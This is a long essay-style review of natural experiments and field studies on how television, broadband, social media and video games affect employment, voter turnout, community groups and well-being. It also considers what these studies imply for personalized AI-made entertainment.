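Barwick and colleagues calculate what would happen if China extended its current limit for minors, three hours of games a week, to university students. Average gaming would fall from 12.1 hours a month to 8, and to about 7.7 once students also responded to their roommates' playing less, a total drop of 37 percent. Multiplying this drop by 2.5 percent, the combined effect of a student's own gaming and that of roommates on starting pay, gives a pay rise of 0.9 percent.

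That calculation assumes that students do not gain at each other's expense. If employers have a fixed number of good jobs and give them to the graduates with the best grades, less gaming by everyone would barely change average pay. Similarly, some of the pay that a heavy gamer loses may go to a classmate, so the harm to graduates as a group, and to their economic leverage, could be smaller than the harm to the individual.

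The table sets these results side by side.

| Setting | Group | Estimated effect | Likely mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| US station launches, 1940s and 1950s | People over 50 | Employment down about 0.3 points per station | More enjoyable retirement |
| US station launches, 1940s and 1950s | People under 50 | About a third as large, not distinguishable from zero | Few could live without wages |
| UK digital switchover, 2008–12 | Mothers | Employment up a little over 2 points, mostly in part-time work and self-employment | Children occupied, less housework |
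| UK digital switchover, 2008–12 | Fathers, and adults without children at home | No significant change in employment | Extra viewing did not displace work |
| Digital switchover in England | State school pupils | Higher test scores, mainly among disadvantaged pupils | Less risky socializing |
| Chinese university, 2018–21 | Students with app use one standard deviation higher | Grades down 0.7 points out of 100, starting pay down 2.3% | Less time in study halls, fewer job applications |

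## Natural experiments on entertainment, voting and community life

Better entertainment could draw people out of public life even if they kept their jobs, since they don't lose pay when they skip a local election. In *Bowling Alone* (2000), the best-known argument that this has happened, the political scientist Robert Putnam described a decline in American civic engagement and trust that began in the 1960s, and suggested that television had played a major part.

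Putnam had little evidence that television was the cause. *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (Olken 2009) says that Putnam's book relies on a single causal study, of television's arrival in three isolated Canadian communities in the 1970s. Many other studies had compared heavy viewers with light ones, but Olken points out that people may watch a lot of television because their village has few active groups, rather than the other way round.

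Entertainment could weaken civic life by taking up time people would otherwise spend on it. It could also replace the news, so that people no longer know who is standing for office or why it matters. Or it could change people's attitudes, such as by making them more content with their rulers or less trusting of their neighbors. Any absorbing pastime will do damage if the problem is lost time, but a medium that both entertains and informs may do none if the problem is lost news.

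### Television and American elections

Gentzkow (2006), in *Television and Voter Turnout*, used the same gradual spread of American television that economists later used to study retirement. The timing of that spread was partly accidental because the government banned the construction of new stations during the Second World War, and the regulator issued no new licenses between September 1948 and April 1952 while it worked out how to stop stations interfering with each other.

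Large, rich cities still got television first, and their politics may have been changing for other reasons. But a city's signal reached the countryside up to about 100 miles away. Newton County, Indiana, had no urban population and only 27 people per square mile, yet it belonged to Chicago's television market. Gentzkow could compare places like it with equally rural counties that got television later because they were too far from a large city.

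Turnout in midterm elections, when Americans vote for Congress but not for a president, fell by about 2 percentage points for every decade a county had television. Based on the standard error, the plausible range is about 1 to 3 points. In presidential years the estimated fall is only 0.7 points a decade, and the true effect may be zero.

Outside the South, average midterm turnout was 11 points lower in the 1980s and 1990s than in the 1950s, and presidential turnout was 13 points lower. In Gentzkow's preferred calculation, television accounts for 5.6 points of the midterm decline, or half, and 3.1 points of the presidential decline, or about a quarter. Both shares are uncertain because it is unclear from the data how quickly the effect fades as television becomes familiar. Other versions of the calculation give 4.1 to 9.5 points for midterms and 1.3 to 6.2 for presidential elections.

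The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Gentzkow divided the counties into thirds by population, density, income and other characteristics, and estimated the effect in each third. All 18 estimates were negative, and 17 were statistically significant. If some other change in city life had caused the effect, it would have been concentrated in the most urban counties, but it was not.

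### News crowded out by entertainment

By 1950, households with a television watched it for four and a half hours a day. Voting takes perhaps an hour every two years, so few people can have failed to vote for lack of time. Television also reduced turnout mainly in midterms, which a shortage of time does not explain well, since voting in a midterm takes about as long as voting in a presidential election.

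A shortage of news on television might explain this. Until 1963, the evening news on the two largest American networks lasted 15 minutes. Local stations typically scheduled half an hour of news, including 20 minutes of sport and weather. In the early 1950s, network radio carried about seven times as much regular news as network television. Viewers could learn about the presidential race from television but would hear very little about the candidates for their local seat in Congress.

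Gentzkow tested this explanation with a national survey from 1952, when some counties had television and similar ones did not. People in counties with television were about 11 percentage points less likely to have read about the campaign in a newspaper and 28 points less likely to have heard about it on the radio. Those who intended to vote were 25 points less likely than intended voters in counties without television to be able to name a candidate for the House of Representatives. Television had no significant effect on whether they could name a candidate for senator or governor before the election.

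The 25-point figure is hard to take literally, since only 26 percent of all respondents could name a House candidate. Its standard error is 12 points, so the true effect could be much smaller. The survey also covers a single year, so Gentzkow could not check whether people in the television counties already knew less before television arrived.

Another test used the number of congressional districts that a station served, because a station whose audience is split between ten districts can give little coverage to any one race. As the news explanation predicts, television reduced midterm turnout more in markets with more districts, while the number of districts made no difference in presidential years. But the number of districts also made no difference to how many people could name a House candidate, so the test found no evidence for one step in the explanation, that less coverage left people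 knowing less about the candidates.

Radio had also brought a lot of entertainment into American homes, but Gentzkow cites research by David Strömberg that found radio raised turnout in elections for governor. People can listen to the radio while they read a newspaper, and newspaper circulation started to fall with the arrival of television, not radio.

Norway is a useful comparison because it introduced public and commercial television at different times. Its public service, modeled on the BBC, began in 1960, but mountains delayed the signal to some places by up to two decades. According to BI Norwegian Business School's *How public broadcasters influence voting behaviour* (2017), the service was meant to offer serious, educational programs and avoid the "stupefying effects" of commercial television. *The Impact of State Television on Voter Turnout* (2016) compared municipalities before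 and after the signal reached them and found that public television can increase political participation.

After Norway liberalized broadcasting in 1981, cable networks brought in commercial channels at different times in different places. *The Impact of Commercial Television on Turnout and Public Policy* (Ellingsen and Hernæs, 2018) found that turnout in municipal elections fell as more homes got cable. People in areas with cable also came across less political information in the media.

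Public and commercial television both took up people's evenings, but they had opposite effects on voting. This again suggests that what people watch matters more than how long they watch. The comparison is imperfect, because a single public channel probably took up less of people's time than several commercial ones.

Public television is not always better for voter turnout than private television. 190researchblog's *National Content, Local Consequences* describes research by Mathias Bühler and Andrew Dickens on Canada, where early television markets could have a public station or a private one, but not both. Public stations concentrated on national programs, and turnout in their districts was 2.1 percentage points lower than in districts without television. Private stations also broadcast local news, and turnout in their districts did not measurably change.

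A Canadian waiting for a variety show on television in the 1950s might see the local news. AI-made entertainment that follows one person's tastes need not include any news, so a viewer who isn't interested in politics may never come across the news by accident.

### Village groups in Indonesia

Voting is rare and brief. Clubs and committees take more time, so they are a better test of whether entertainment competes with civic life for people's hours. Olken studied more than 600 villages on the Indonesian island of Java. The average village had 179 groups, including Koran study circles, neighborhood associations, school committees and savings clubs, and the average adult attended about one meeting a week.

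Mountains blocked some television signals and not others, so neighboring areas could receive different numbers of channels. Before private television arrived, the areas that later had good reception were broadly similar to the rest in their religious buildings, clubs and schools. Olken left out two areas with extreme reception because including them made the groups less alike, but the results were similar either way.

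Each additional channel led people to spend about 7 more minutes a day watching television. They also spent about 7 more minutes listening to the radio, probably because places with good television reception also have good radio reception. According to local leaders, villages had 7 percent fewer groups for each additional channel (standard error 2.6), and attendance per adult was 11 percent lower (standard error 4.5). Villagers reported taking part in 4 percent fewer kinds of groups, which is significant only at the 10 percent level. They also reported 4 percent fewer meetings, which could be chance.

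Fourteen minutes a day adds up to about 21 hours over three months. Over the same period, an additional channel led the average adult to attend about one fewer meeting. Even a long meeting would take up only a small part of those 21 hours, so most of the extra time must have come from other activities, or people listened to the radio while doing something else. Lack of time can't have forced many villagers to give up their groups. It seems more likely that an evening at home had become more attractive than an evening at a meeting.

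The largest decline was in groups connected with village government, such as neighborhood associations, school committees and the volunteer teams that maintain public facilities. Attendance at religious groups did not fall. The number of groups that ran a savings club fell by 14 percent per channel. People did not replace meetings with informal visits to friends, which seem if anything to have declined too.

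Olken checked the result with national surveys from before and after 1993, when private television began to spread beyond the capital. Each additional channel lowered the share of people who took part in any social organization by 2.4 percentage points, but it lowered the number of types of organization in a village by only 0.014, out of the four types that both surveys covered. At those rates, going from one channel to the average of about six would lower participation by 12 points and the number of types by 0.07, so some groups evidently survive with fewer members.

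The national result relies on village heads' answers about which channels their village could receive. Olken reports in a footnote that when he used those answers for the Java villages instead of the households' own reports, the number of channels no longer predicted how much people watched or how many groups they had. The village heads may have counted channels that came in too poorly to watch. But if their answers don't predict viewing in Java, it is unclear why they should capture the effect of viewing in the rest of the country.

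As television spread, the average number of types of community organization in a village rose from 2.8 out of four in 1990 to 3.2 in 2003. Television may have slowed this growth, but other changes in Indonesian society outweighed any such effect.

### Emptier meetings without more corruption

Putnam had argued that places with weaker community life are governed worse. If so, villages with good television reception should have lost some control over their officials. Olken could test this because every village in the study was building a road with public money, and officials had to plan the project and account for the spending at open meetings.

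Observers attended four of these meetings in each village and recorded who came, who spoke and what happened. After the road was finished, engineers dug samples out of it, surveyed local prices and asked workers about their wages to estimate what the road had actually cost. On average, the village's reported cost was about a quarter higher than their estimate, and Olken treats the difference as a measure of theft.

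Each additional channel reduced attendance by 3 percent. It did not reduce the number of people who spoke, the chance that someone raised a problem related to corruption or the chance that the meeting took serious action, such as replacing a supplier or requesting an audit. The share of the money that went missing fell by about 3 percentage points per channel, with a standard error of 1.9. This decrease is not statistically significant in every version of the analysis, but the estimate rules out more than a very small increase in theft.

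This is the most direct evidence on whether entertainment reduces people's control over those who govern them, and it goes against the disempowerment argument. An experiment Olken ran in the same villages supports this evidence. Additional invitations brought more people to the meetings but had no significant effect on how much money went missing.

However, the test covers only a small loss of participation. A typical meeting had about 43 people, of whom 8 spoke. One additional channel reduced attendance by about one person, and the number of speakers stayed the same. A village can probably do without a few people who don't speak, as long as someone still asks how the building materials were used. The result doesn't show what would happen if the eight speakers also stayed at home.

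Besides the village meeting, officials who wanted to steal faced other checks. Outside auditors examined some of the projects, and 99 percent of those surveyed had voted in the most recent parliamentary election. Attendance may matter more in places without other oversight, although the study provides no way to test this.

### Broadband in Britain

The internet can entertain people for as long as they like, but it can also help them find a campaign to join. Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues (2022), in *Broadband Internet and social capital*, studied which effect was stronger in the United Kingdom. British broadband long ran over copper telephone wires, whose signal weakens with distance from the local telephone exchange. Engineers laid out the network in the 1930s, when this distance made no difference to phone calls, but from about 2005 that distance largely determined a household's internet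 speed.

Geraci and colleagues used surveys that followed the same people from the 1990s until 2017. Before broadband spread, civic engagement followed similar trends near telephone exchanges and far from them, but afterwards it declined among people who lived near one. Living 1.8 kilometers closer to the exchange (one standard deviation) lowered the share of people who belonged to any of the organizations in the survey by 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 28 percent.

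Participation in political parties fell by about 0.6 percentage points from an average of 2.8 percent, or roughly a fifth. It fell by about a tenth in voluntary service groups and slightly in trade unions, and there was no clear effect on professional associations, environmental groups or scouts. Geraci and colleagues calculate that faster connections deterred about 450,000 people nationwide from taking part.

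Up to 2008, when the survey dropped these questions, people with faster connections met friends, talked to neighbors and went to the cinema about as often as others. They were also no less likely to think that most people can be trusted, whereas in Indonesia television reduced trust as well as participation. The British pattern looks more like a change in how people spend their spare time than a general withdrawal from each other, with unpaid work for strangers declining first.

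The British effect is larger than the measured difference in broadband access can explain. Living 1.8 kilometers closer to an exchange made people only about 0.9 percentage points more likely to have broadband at home and about 1 point more likely to use the internet every day, but it lowered participation by 1.3 points. Even if everyone who got broadband because of a nearby exchange had left every organization, participation would have fallen by less than that. Most of the effect must therefore come from people who would have been online anyway and did more there because the connection was faster. Geraci and colleagues warn that many people did not know whether they had broadband, which may hide part of the difference in access.

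### No such effect in Germany

*Surfing Alone?* (Bauernschuster, Falck and Woessmann, 2014) found no harm from broadband in Germany. After reunification, the state telephone company installed an advanced fiber-optic system in areas with 11 percent of East German households. The system later turned out to be incompatible with the standard broadband technology, so many of these households could not get fast internet for years. They were similar to other East Germans in income, education and age, and had been about as active in their communities before broadband.

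Bauernschuster and colleagues estimated how broadband affected visits to friends, cultural events, volunteering, political activity and interest in politics. Almost all of the estimates were positive, and the effect on an index combining these outcomes was positive and statistically significant. The individual estimates from East Germany are imprecise, but a separate analysis that followed people across the whole country as they got broadband rules out large negative effects. East German election records rule out even a small fall in turnout. Deutsche Telekom, which sells broadband, partly funded the research.

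Geraci and colleagues suggest that people in Britain and Germany used the internet differently. In 2005, British users were more likely to go online for shopping, games and other private entertainment, while Germans were more likely to use it to learn, keep in touch with people and follow public affairs. Germans had also been more active in their communities to begin with. This would fit the idea that the harm comes from entertainment rather than the internet itself. But researchers proposed this explanation after seeing both results, and the two countries differ in many other ways.

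Broadband seems to have increased voting in Norway. *Does High-speed Internet Erode Voter Turnout?* (Ellingsen, Hernæs and Skorge, 2024) studied a public program that extended broadband to municipalities at different times between 2000 and 2008. When coverage rose by 72 percentage points between two local elections, turnout rose by about 1 point. The internet mostly added to other sources of political news instead of replacing them, especially for young people. Local newspapers moved online without losing readers, and their coverage became more serious.

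Ellingsen and colleagues also estimate that a 41-point rise in the share of households subscribing to broadband increased turnout by 3.8 points. That would mean getting broadband made a person about 9 points more likely to vote, which seems too large an effect to come only from faster access to the local paper. Political parties may also have found it easier to reach voters, including those without broadband.

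The table brings together the results on turnout.

| Medium | Effect on turnout | Effect on political news |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial television, United States | Down 2 points a decade in midterms, 0.7 or possibly zero in presidential years | Replaced newspapers and radio, with little local coverage |
| Public television, Norway | Up | Serious and educational programs |
| Commercial cable television, Norway | Down in municipal elections | Less exposure to political information |
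| Public television, Canada | Down 2.1 points | Mainly national programs |
| Private television, Canada | No measurable change | Local news alongside national programs |
| Broadband, Norway | Up 1 point for 72 points more coverage | Added to existing news sources |
| Broadband, East Germany | No fall | More interest in politics |

All of these media could fill an evening, but turnout fell only where people were likely to see less news about the election. This pattern supports the news explanation much better than the time explanation. Some studies don't fit it as well. Ellingsen and colleagues cite research that found broadband lowered turnout in West Germany, where it reduced television viewing but not newspaper circulation. According to Geraci and colleagues, broadband in Italy at first drew people away from politics, but social media later revived their interest and encouraged new forms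 of participation.

Falling turnout would be more worrying if people who stop voting lose the habit. Hernæs (2015), in *Essays in applied microeconomics*, used a natural experiment in Norway that gave some young people the vote earlier than others. Those who could vote earlier were much more likely to turn out in their first election, largely because of their parents' influence, but no more likely to vote in later ones. Voting in one early election evidently does not create a lasting habit, so missing one election may not break the habit either, though twenty years without voting could.

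### Contentment and political judgment

People could keep voting and still lose control of their rulers if entertainment made them easier to satisfy or mislead. The best-known evidence comes from communist East Germany, where most people could watch West German television but the signal did not reach the area around Dresden. Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, used this gap in coverage and surveys that the regime had kept secret to study the effects of Western television. East Germans who could watch it were more satisfied with life in East Germany and more supportive of the regime. They watched it mainly for entertainment, and Kern and Hainmueller argue that it made life under communism more bearable.

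The comparison depends heavily on one region, Dresden, which may have differed from the rest of the country in other ways. The regime collapsed in 1989 after mass protests in cities such as Leipzig, where people had been watching Western television for years. Entertainment may have made people more patient with their rulers, but it did not stop them from removing them when they got the chance.

In Indonesia, more television and radio had the opposite effect on attitudes. Each additional channel lowered the share of villagers reporting trust in the government by 3.6 percentage points, in the president by 3.3 and in the village head by 4. Indonesian channels carried both news and entertainment, and Olken did not separate the two, so critical reporting may have caused some of the distrust. But the result shows that people with more to watch do not always become more content with those in power.

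Social media can have opposing political effects at once. Geraci and colleagues describe research which found that VK, a Russian social network, helped people organize protests against electoral fraud in 2011. But overall support for the government was also higher in places where more people used VK.

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested whether people look for political information when they are free to do so. They gave university students in Beijing a free tool for getting around China's internet censorship and followed them for 18 months. Access alone did not lead the students to read politically sensitive news. But students who were also temporarily encouraged to visit foreign news sites kept reading them after the encouragement ended, and their knowledge, beliefs and political attitudes changed considerably.

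The experiment did not vary how much entertainment the students had, so it can't show that entertainment kept them from the news. It does show that people may ignore information that would change their minds, and that a government may not need to block everything to keep them uninformed. The lasting effect of the encouragement is more hopeful. It suggests that the students lacked interest partly because they didn't know what they were missing.

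Entertainment might also affect how well people judge politicians. In the early 1980s, the businessman Silvio Berlusconi's private television network, which offered light entertainment, reached some parts of Italy before others. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) found that people who had received the network early were more likely to vote for Berlusconi's party when he first ran for office in 1994, and the difference lasted for five elections. Biased news can't explain the difference, because the network did not broadcast news until years later, when it reached the whole country.

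The effect was strongest among the heaviest viewers, who were the very young and the elderly. People who had watched as children did worse on measures of cognitive skill as adults and were less civic-minded. Durante and colleagues argue that this made them more receptive to populist rhetoric. The study is about how these people voted, so they were still taking part in politics. A count of voters or association members would not show this kind of change.

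Norwegian evidence makes the effect on skills more believable. Hernæs reports that the spread of commercial television lowered young people's scores on ability tests and made them less likely to finish high school. The effects were especially large for children who were in elementary school when it arrived. Young Norwegians read much less as commercial television spread, which may explain why they did worse while English pupils did better after the digital switchover.

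## Experiments and surveys on whether more entertainment leaves people better off

Television that makes children read less and leave school early does them harm, even if they enjoy it. An adult who turns down a job because he would rather stay at home is a harder case. If he refuses $13 an hour, economists usually infer that a free hour is worth more than $13 to him. When a game improves, he can still live as he did before, so if he works less and plays more, he presumably prefers to. By this reasoning, people who work less because entertainment has improved are better off.

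### The case for more leisure

Hurst observed that lower-skilled young men became happier while fewer of them had jobs, which fits this view. But the finding covers the whole group, including the many who were still working, so it does not show that the men without jobs became happier.

Alex Tabarrok, who compared 40 percent unemployment to a three-day week, thinks people are too quick to picture unemployment rather than a shorter week. He calculates that annual working hours in America have fallen from nearly 3,000 in 1870 to about 1,800 without a matching rise in unemployment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*). Work took up roughly 30 percent of a person's life then and takes up about 10 percent now, partly because childhood and retirement have grown longer. Tabarrok would welcome AI cutting that to 5 percent over the next fifty years,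 and wants governments to declare an "AI dividend" by creating more holidays.

The same cut in total working hours can affect well-being differently depending on how it is shared, though. Suppose 100 people earn $200 a day for a five-day week, and employers then want only 300 days of work a week instead of 500. If 60 people keep their full-time jobs, each earns $1,000 a week and the other 40 earn nothing. If everyone works three days, each earns $600. Total pay is the same, but gaining $600 matters far more to someone with nothing than losing $400 does to someone with $1,000. The first two free days are also probably worth more to a tired worker than the fourth and fifth are to someone who has the whole week off.

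Tabarrok accepts that the outcome depends on how society shares the gains. The young American men looked more like the 40 unemployed than the 100 part-timers. They also lacked the fast-rising pay that made up for shorter hours during most of the long decline he describes.

Workers also may not get to choose shorter hours. Lichtenberg describes a chief technology officer who used AI to cut eight hours of work to two, then filled the saved time with more work. AI would lead to a three-day week only if employers like this one agreed to it or governments required it.

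### Phone use that people would rather avoid

We also can't infer that people benefit from an activity they choose if they do more of it than they meant to. Economists say that someone has a self-control problem if they consume more today than they would have chosen in advance. Habit can make the problem worse, because each evening spent on a phone increases the desire to spend the next one the same way.

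*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measured both in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults recruited through ads on Facebook and Instagram. The participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers offered one randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. These participants cut back by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. This weakened their habit, and they still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

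The researchers gave another randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily time limits, which in most cases the participants could not immediately override. Though nobody paid them to use it, 78 percent set limits that restricted their use and kept doing so into the final weeks, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day. Participants were willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep the tool for three weeks, which someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to do.

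Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to these results to estimate how much people would use their phones if they had no self-control problems. Based on the time limits, they estimate that self-control problems directly add 22 minutes of use a day. In the model, this extra use strengthens the habit, which leads to more use later, and the long-run total is 48 minutes a day, or 31 percent of use. More than half of that total therefore comes from how the model represents habit formation, rather than from what participants did in the experiment.

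Individuals also differ widely from the average. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), reports that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. About 42 percent did not want to change how much they used their phones.

Allcott and colleagues value the loss from 48 minutes of social media overuse a day at only $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about 28 cents per hour. The figure is so low because people still get something out of the extra time. A woman who meant to stop scrolling at ten and stopped at eleven got only a little less from that hour than she would have got from going to bed. Across all American social media users, the loss comes to about $20 billion a year. By comparison, estimates of what users gain from a single platform range from $50 billion to more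 than $300 billion a year.

So people can overuse something and still be better off for having it. These estimates are from 2020, before short videos, which may be harder to put down, spread to every platform. AI-made entertainment tailored to each viewer could be harder still. The harm also doesn't stay small if overuse grows. People who stray a little from their plans give up something only slightly better, but someone who plays until four in the morning may be giving up the next day's work.

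A loss of 48 minutes a day is also much more time than better games seem to have taken from work, which Aguiar and colleagues estimate at about 50 minutes a week for young men. The men might have preferred to spend all of those minutes working, but the phone experiment can't show this because it did not measure working hours.

### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

If people overuse social media, they might feel better without it. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) tested this before the 2020 American presidential election. Meta, which owns both platforms, was a partner in the study but could not block any of the results. The experiment included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all of whom spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform and had agreed to leave it for $25 a week.

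The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27 percent of them $150 to stay away for six weeks. They offered the others $25 to stay away for just the first week, so that everyone would experience deactivating an account. At the end, both groups answered questions about how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

Five extra weeks without Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations. That would move the middle person in a ranking of 100 people, from least to most content, up about two places. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04 standard deviations, but that effect is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the many other outcomes the researchers examined. The average psychological intervention, such as a course of therapy, improves emotional state by about 0.27 standard deviations.

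Two of the same researchers published an earlier experiment in 2020, with about a twentieth as many participants. In that experiment, four weeks without Facebook raised a broader index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. People paid to cut back in the phone experiment improved by the same amount. They reported better concentration and less distraction, but no significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

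These results consistently show that using less social media makes people feel slightly better, but not that less entertainment does. People who left Instagram spent all of the time they saved on other phone apps, and people who left Facebook spent most of it that way. The experiment therefore mostly compared Facebook and Instagram with other phone apps. Someone who replaced an hour of Instagram with an hour of YouTube had as much entertainment as before.

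The participants had also agreed to leave the platforms for $25 a week. People who would have refused that sum presumably get more out of the platforms and might have felt worse without them.

### Users who would pay to have a platform switched off

People may have good reason to stay on a platform that makes them slightly unhappy if everyone they know is on it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, call a product a trap if its active users would prefer it not to exist. In an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students, they tested whether TikTok and Instagram are traps.

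The researchers first asked each student how much money they would need to leave the platform for four weeks while everyone else stayed. To encourage honest answers, the researchers said they might later offer some students a randomly chosen sum, but only if it was at least as much as the student had asked for. A student who exaggerated risked missing an offer they would have liked.

They then asked how much students would need to be paid to leave if the other participating students at their university were also being asked to leave. Finally, they asked what each student would pay, or would need to be paid, for all participating students to leave together. The table gives average answers from Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*.

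| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a user needs to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment a user needs if other students are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount a user would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Amount students would pay for everyone to leave, counting non-users | $43 | $9 |
| Share of users who value the platform's existence negatively | 60% | 46% |

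A student with average answers is $24 worse off when she and others on her campus use TikTok than she would be if the campus had no TikTok. If she alone quit, she would lose another $55, leaving her $79 worse off than on a campus without TikTok, so she keeps using it. An economist who looked only at the $55 would conclude that TikTok benefits her.

When Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map apps, people placed a positive value on the apps' existence, and only 5 percent said they would prefer a world without them. A general dislike of technology therefore does not explain the students' answers.

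When asked directly, 33 percent of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without it, far fewer than the 60 percent who valued it negatively when money was involved. The question involving money was about a month's break shared with the whole campus, which may appeal to people who would miss TikTok if it disappeared for good. For Instagram, 57 percent preferred a world without it, which was more than the share who valued it negatively when money was involved.

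The offer to switch off a platform for a whole campus was also conditional. According to the working-paper version, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), the researchers would carry it out only if they recruited two thirds of the students at a university, and participants put the chance of this at about 45 percent for Instagram. Students who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less, so doubts about the offer probably did not create the result. Still, $6 for four weeks reflects a mild preference, and college students may care more than most people about being left out.

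How far this applies to AI-made entertainment depends on why people feel unable to leave. Bursztyn and colleagues asked Instagram and TikTok users who wished their platform didn't exist why they still used it. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 76 percent of the Instagram users but only 40 percent of the TikTok users. When an AI system makes a video for just one person, that person's friends have no reason to fear missing out on it. Multiplayer games are more like Instagram, because a boy who doesn't play may have nothing to talk about at lunch.

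Solitary entertainment can still leave people who don't use it worse off by keeping others at home. When television spread on Java, the number of village groups fell, so a villager who never watched it had fewer groups to join. If his friends all stayed in, he might as well watch something too, and he would then be in a trap even though nobody had pressed him to watch.

### Benefits from television and game consoles

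Studies of people who gain access to entertainment are more favorable. In *Television, Health, and Happiness*, Chadi and Hoffmann (2021) used the fact that only some areas of West Germany could receive commercial television over the air. They report in the published article (Chadi and Hoffmann, 2026) that television raised life satisfaction and the result held across different groups of viewers.

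Many earlier studies had found that heavy viewers were less happy. Chadi and Hoffmann suggest that unhappy people may simply watch more.

During the pandemic, Japanese shops did not have enough Nintendo Switch and PlayStation 5 consoles, so they held lotteries for the right to buy one. These lotteries allowed an even better test of the effects of video games. Egami, Rahman and colleagues surveyed 97,602 people aged 10 to 69 for *Causal effect of video gaming on mental well-being in Japan 2020–2022* (2024), and compared winners with losers among the 8,192 who had entered a lottery.

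Winning either console lottery improved people's mental health. Switch winners reported about 0.18 standard deviations less psychological distress than losers, and PlayStation winners reported 0.08 less. PlayStation winners were also more satisfied with their lives, by about 0.15 standard deviations. Winners played about half an hour a day more than losers.

Many lottery losers got a console some other way, so the difference between winners and losers understates the effect of owning one. Egami and colleagues adjust for this by scaling the effect up, and estimate that owning a Switch reduced distress by 0.60 standard deviations and owning a PlayStation reduced it by 0.12. The Switch estimate is hard to believe because it is more than twice the effect of an average psychological intervention. The calculation attributes all the effects of winning to owning a console, including any pleasure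 in winning something almost impossible to buy. People who entered more lotteries were also more likely to win one, and Egami and colleagues did not have full information about losing entries, though their checks for this gave similar results.

In the survey by Egami and colleagues, a simple comparison of people who played video games with those who didn't would have been misleading. Players had more psychological distress in two of five estimates, but among lottery entrants, gaming reduced distress. As in West Germany, people who were already struggling may have turned to entertainment. The researchers also found that games helped people with high levels of distress the most.

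The benefits were smaller for people who played more than three hours a day, but few players reach that level. In Kimbrough's study of time diaries, even American men who had been out of work for some time averaged about an hour and a half a day. Such averages include men who did not play at all, though, so some of the others must have played much longer.

American data suggest a weaker link between gaming and well-being. *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being* (Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues, 2025) followed 703 adults who had played Nintendo games for more than 140,000 hours in total. Those who had played more in the past two weeks were neither happier nor unhappier, and the same was true for periods from an hour to a year. People who thought their gaming time was worthwhile did have better well-being. Valuable play may make people happier, or happy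 people may judge their gaming time more favorably.

### Why the results differ

People in Japan and West Germany got something they had not had before, while people in the social media experiments cut back on a platform they already used every day. Both changes can make people feel better if the first hours of a pastime are worth much more than the last. A first console might cheer someone up, while a second hour on Instagram adds little and makes it harder to concentrate. This would also explain why hours of play made no difference among the Nintendo players, who all had a console already.

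The studies also differed in what people would otherwise have been doing. In Japan during the pandemic, many people couldn't see their friends or go out, so a game may have replaced an evening of boredom. Today it might replace a football match or dinner with friends, and its effect on well-being could be much smaller or even negative. The American social media experiments also took place during the pandemic or shortly before an election, but their participants could easily switch to other apps, which would have hidden any effect of having less entertainment overall.

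Participants also chose whether to take part, so each study included many of the people most likely to produce the result it found. The Japanese participants wanted a console enough to enter a lottery, and the Facebook and Instagram users were willing to leave for a modest payment.

People can pay for something that makes them feel worse without contradicting themselves. Someone may demand $50 to leave Instagram because her relatives post photographs of their children there, even if looking at it makes her a little anxious. If she cares more about the photographs than about the anxiety, she is not mistaken about her interests. The trap is a different explanation, in which she would happily give up both if her relatives did the same.

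Apart from the few very large Japanese estimates, the effects are small in both directions. Entertainment does not seem to make most people miserable, and the experiments give little reason to forbid it for their own good. But none of the experiments studied people who gave up a job for entertainment. The effects of using a phone for an hour less each day, or playing a new game for half an hour more, are a poor guide to the effects of spending five years at home.

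### Costs that come later or fall on other people

Hurst worried about the later years of men who spend their twenties out of work. "Playing video games does not put food on their tables," he said. Chicago Booth quotes him calling their prospects "pretty bleak", because they would face weak demand for their labor and the effects of having worked so little.

To see how such a cost could build up, suppose each year of work raises a person's pay by 3 percent. A man who starts work at 27 will then earn about 14 percent less than a man his age who started at 22, and he will never catch up if both keep gaining experience at the same rate. He will fall further behind if employers also distrust applicants who have been out of work for five years. But he may lose much less if the only jobs open to him at 22 teach him nothing.

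He might have foreseen all this and decided that the games were worth it. But the phone experiment gives some reason to doubt that people weigh later effects properly, even when they foresee them. Participants knew three weeks in advance that they would be paid to cut back, and they correctly predicted that cutting back would weaken their habit. They could have made the paid weeks easier by cutting back early, but they barely did. Their response was only about 12 percent of what the model predicts for people who take full account of habit. People may think harder about a career than about a few hours of screen time because it matters more, but any harm to it also comes much later.

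Men who were 25 when Hurst spoke in 2016 are now 35, old enough for researchers to test his prediction against their earnings. Heavy phone users at the Chinese university had slightly lower starting pay, which fits his prediction, but those students did take a first job.

Other people bear some of the costs from the start. Chicago Booth reports that few of the jobless young men received unemployment benefits, disability payments or food assistance, and that many relied on their families instead. Suppose a man could earn $15 an hour. He would pay $3 in tax and spend $2 on food that his parents now buy him, so working would leave him with $10. If a free hour is worth $11 to him, he gains $1 by staying at home. But his parents lose $2 and the government loses $3, a total of five times his gain.

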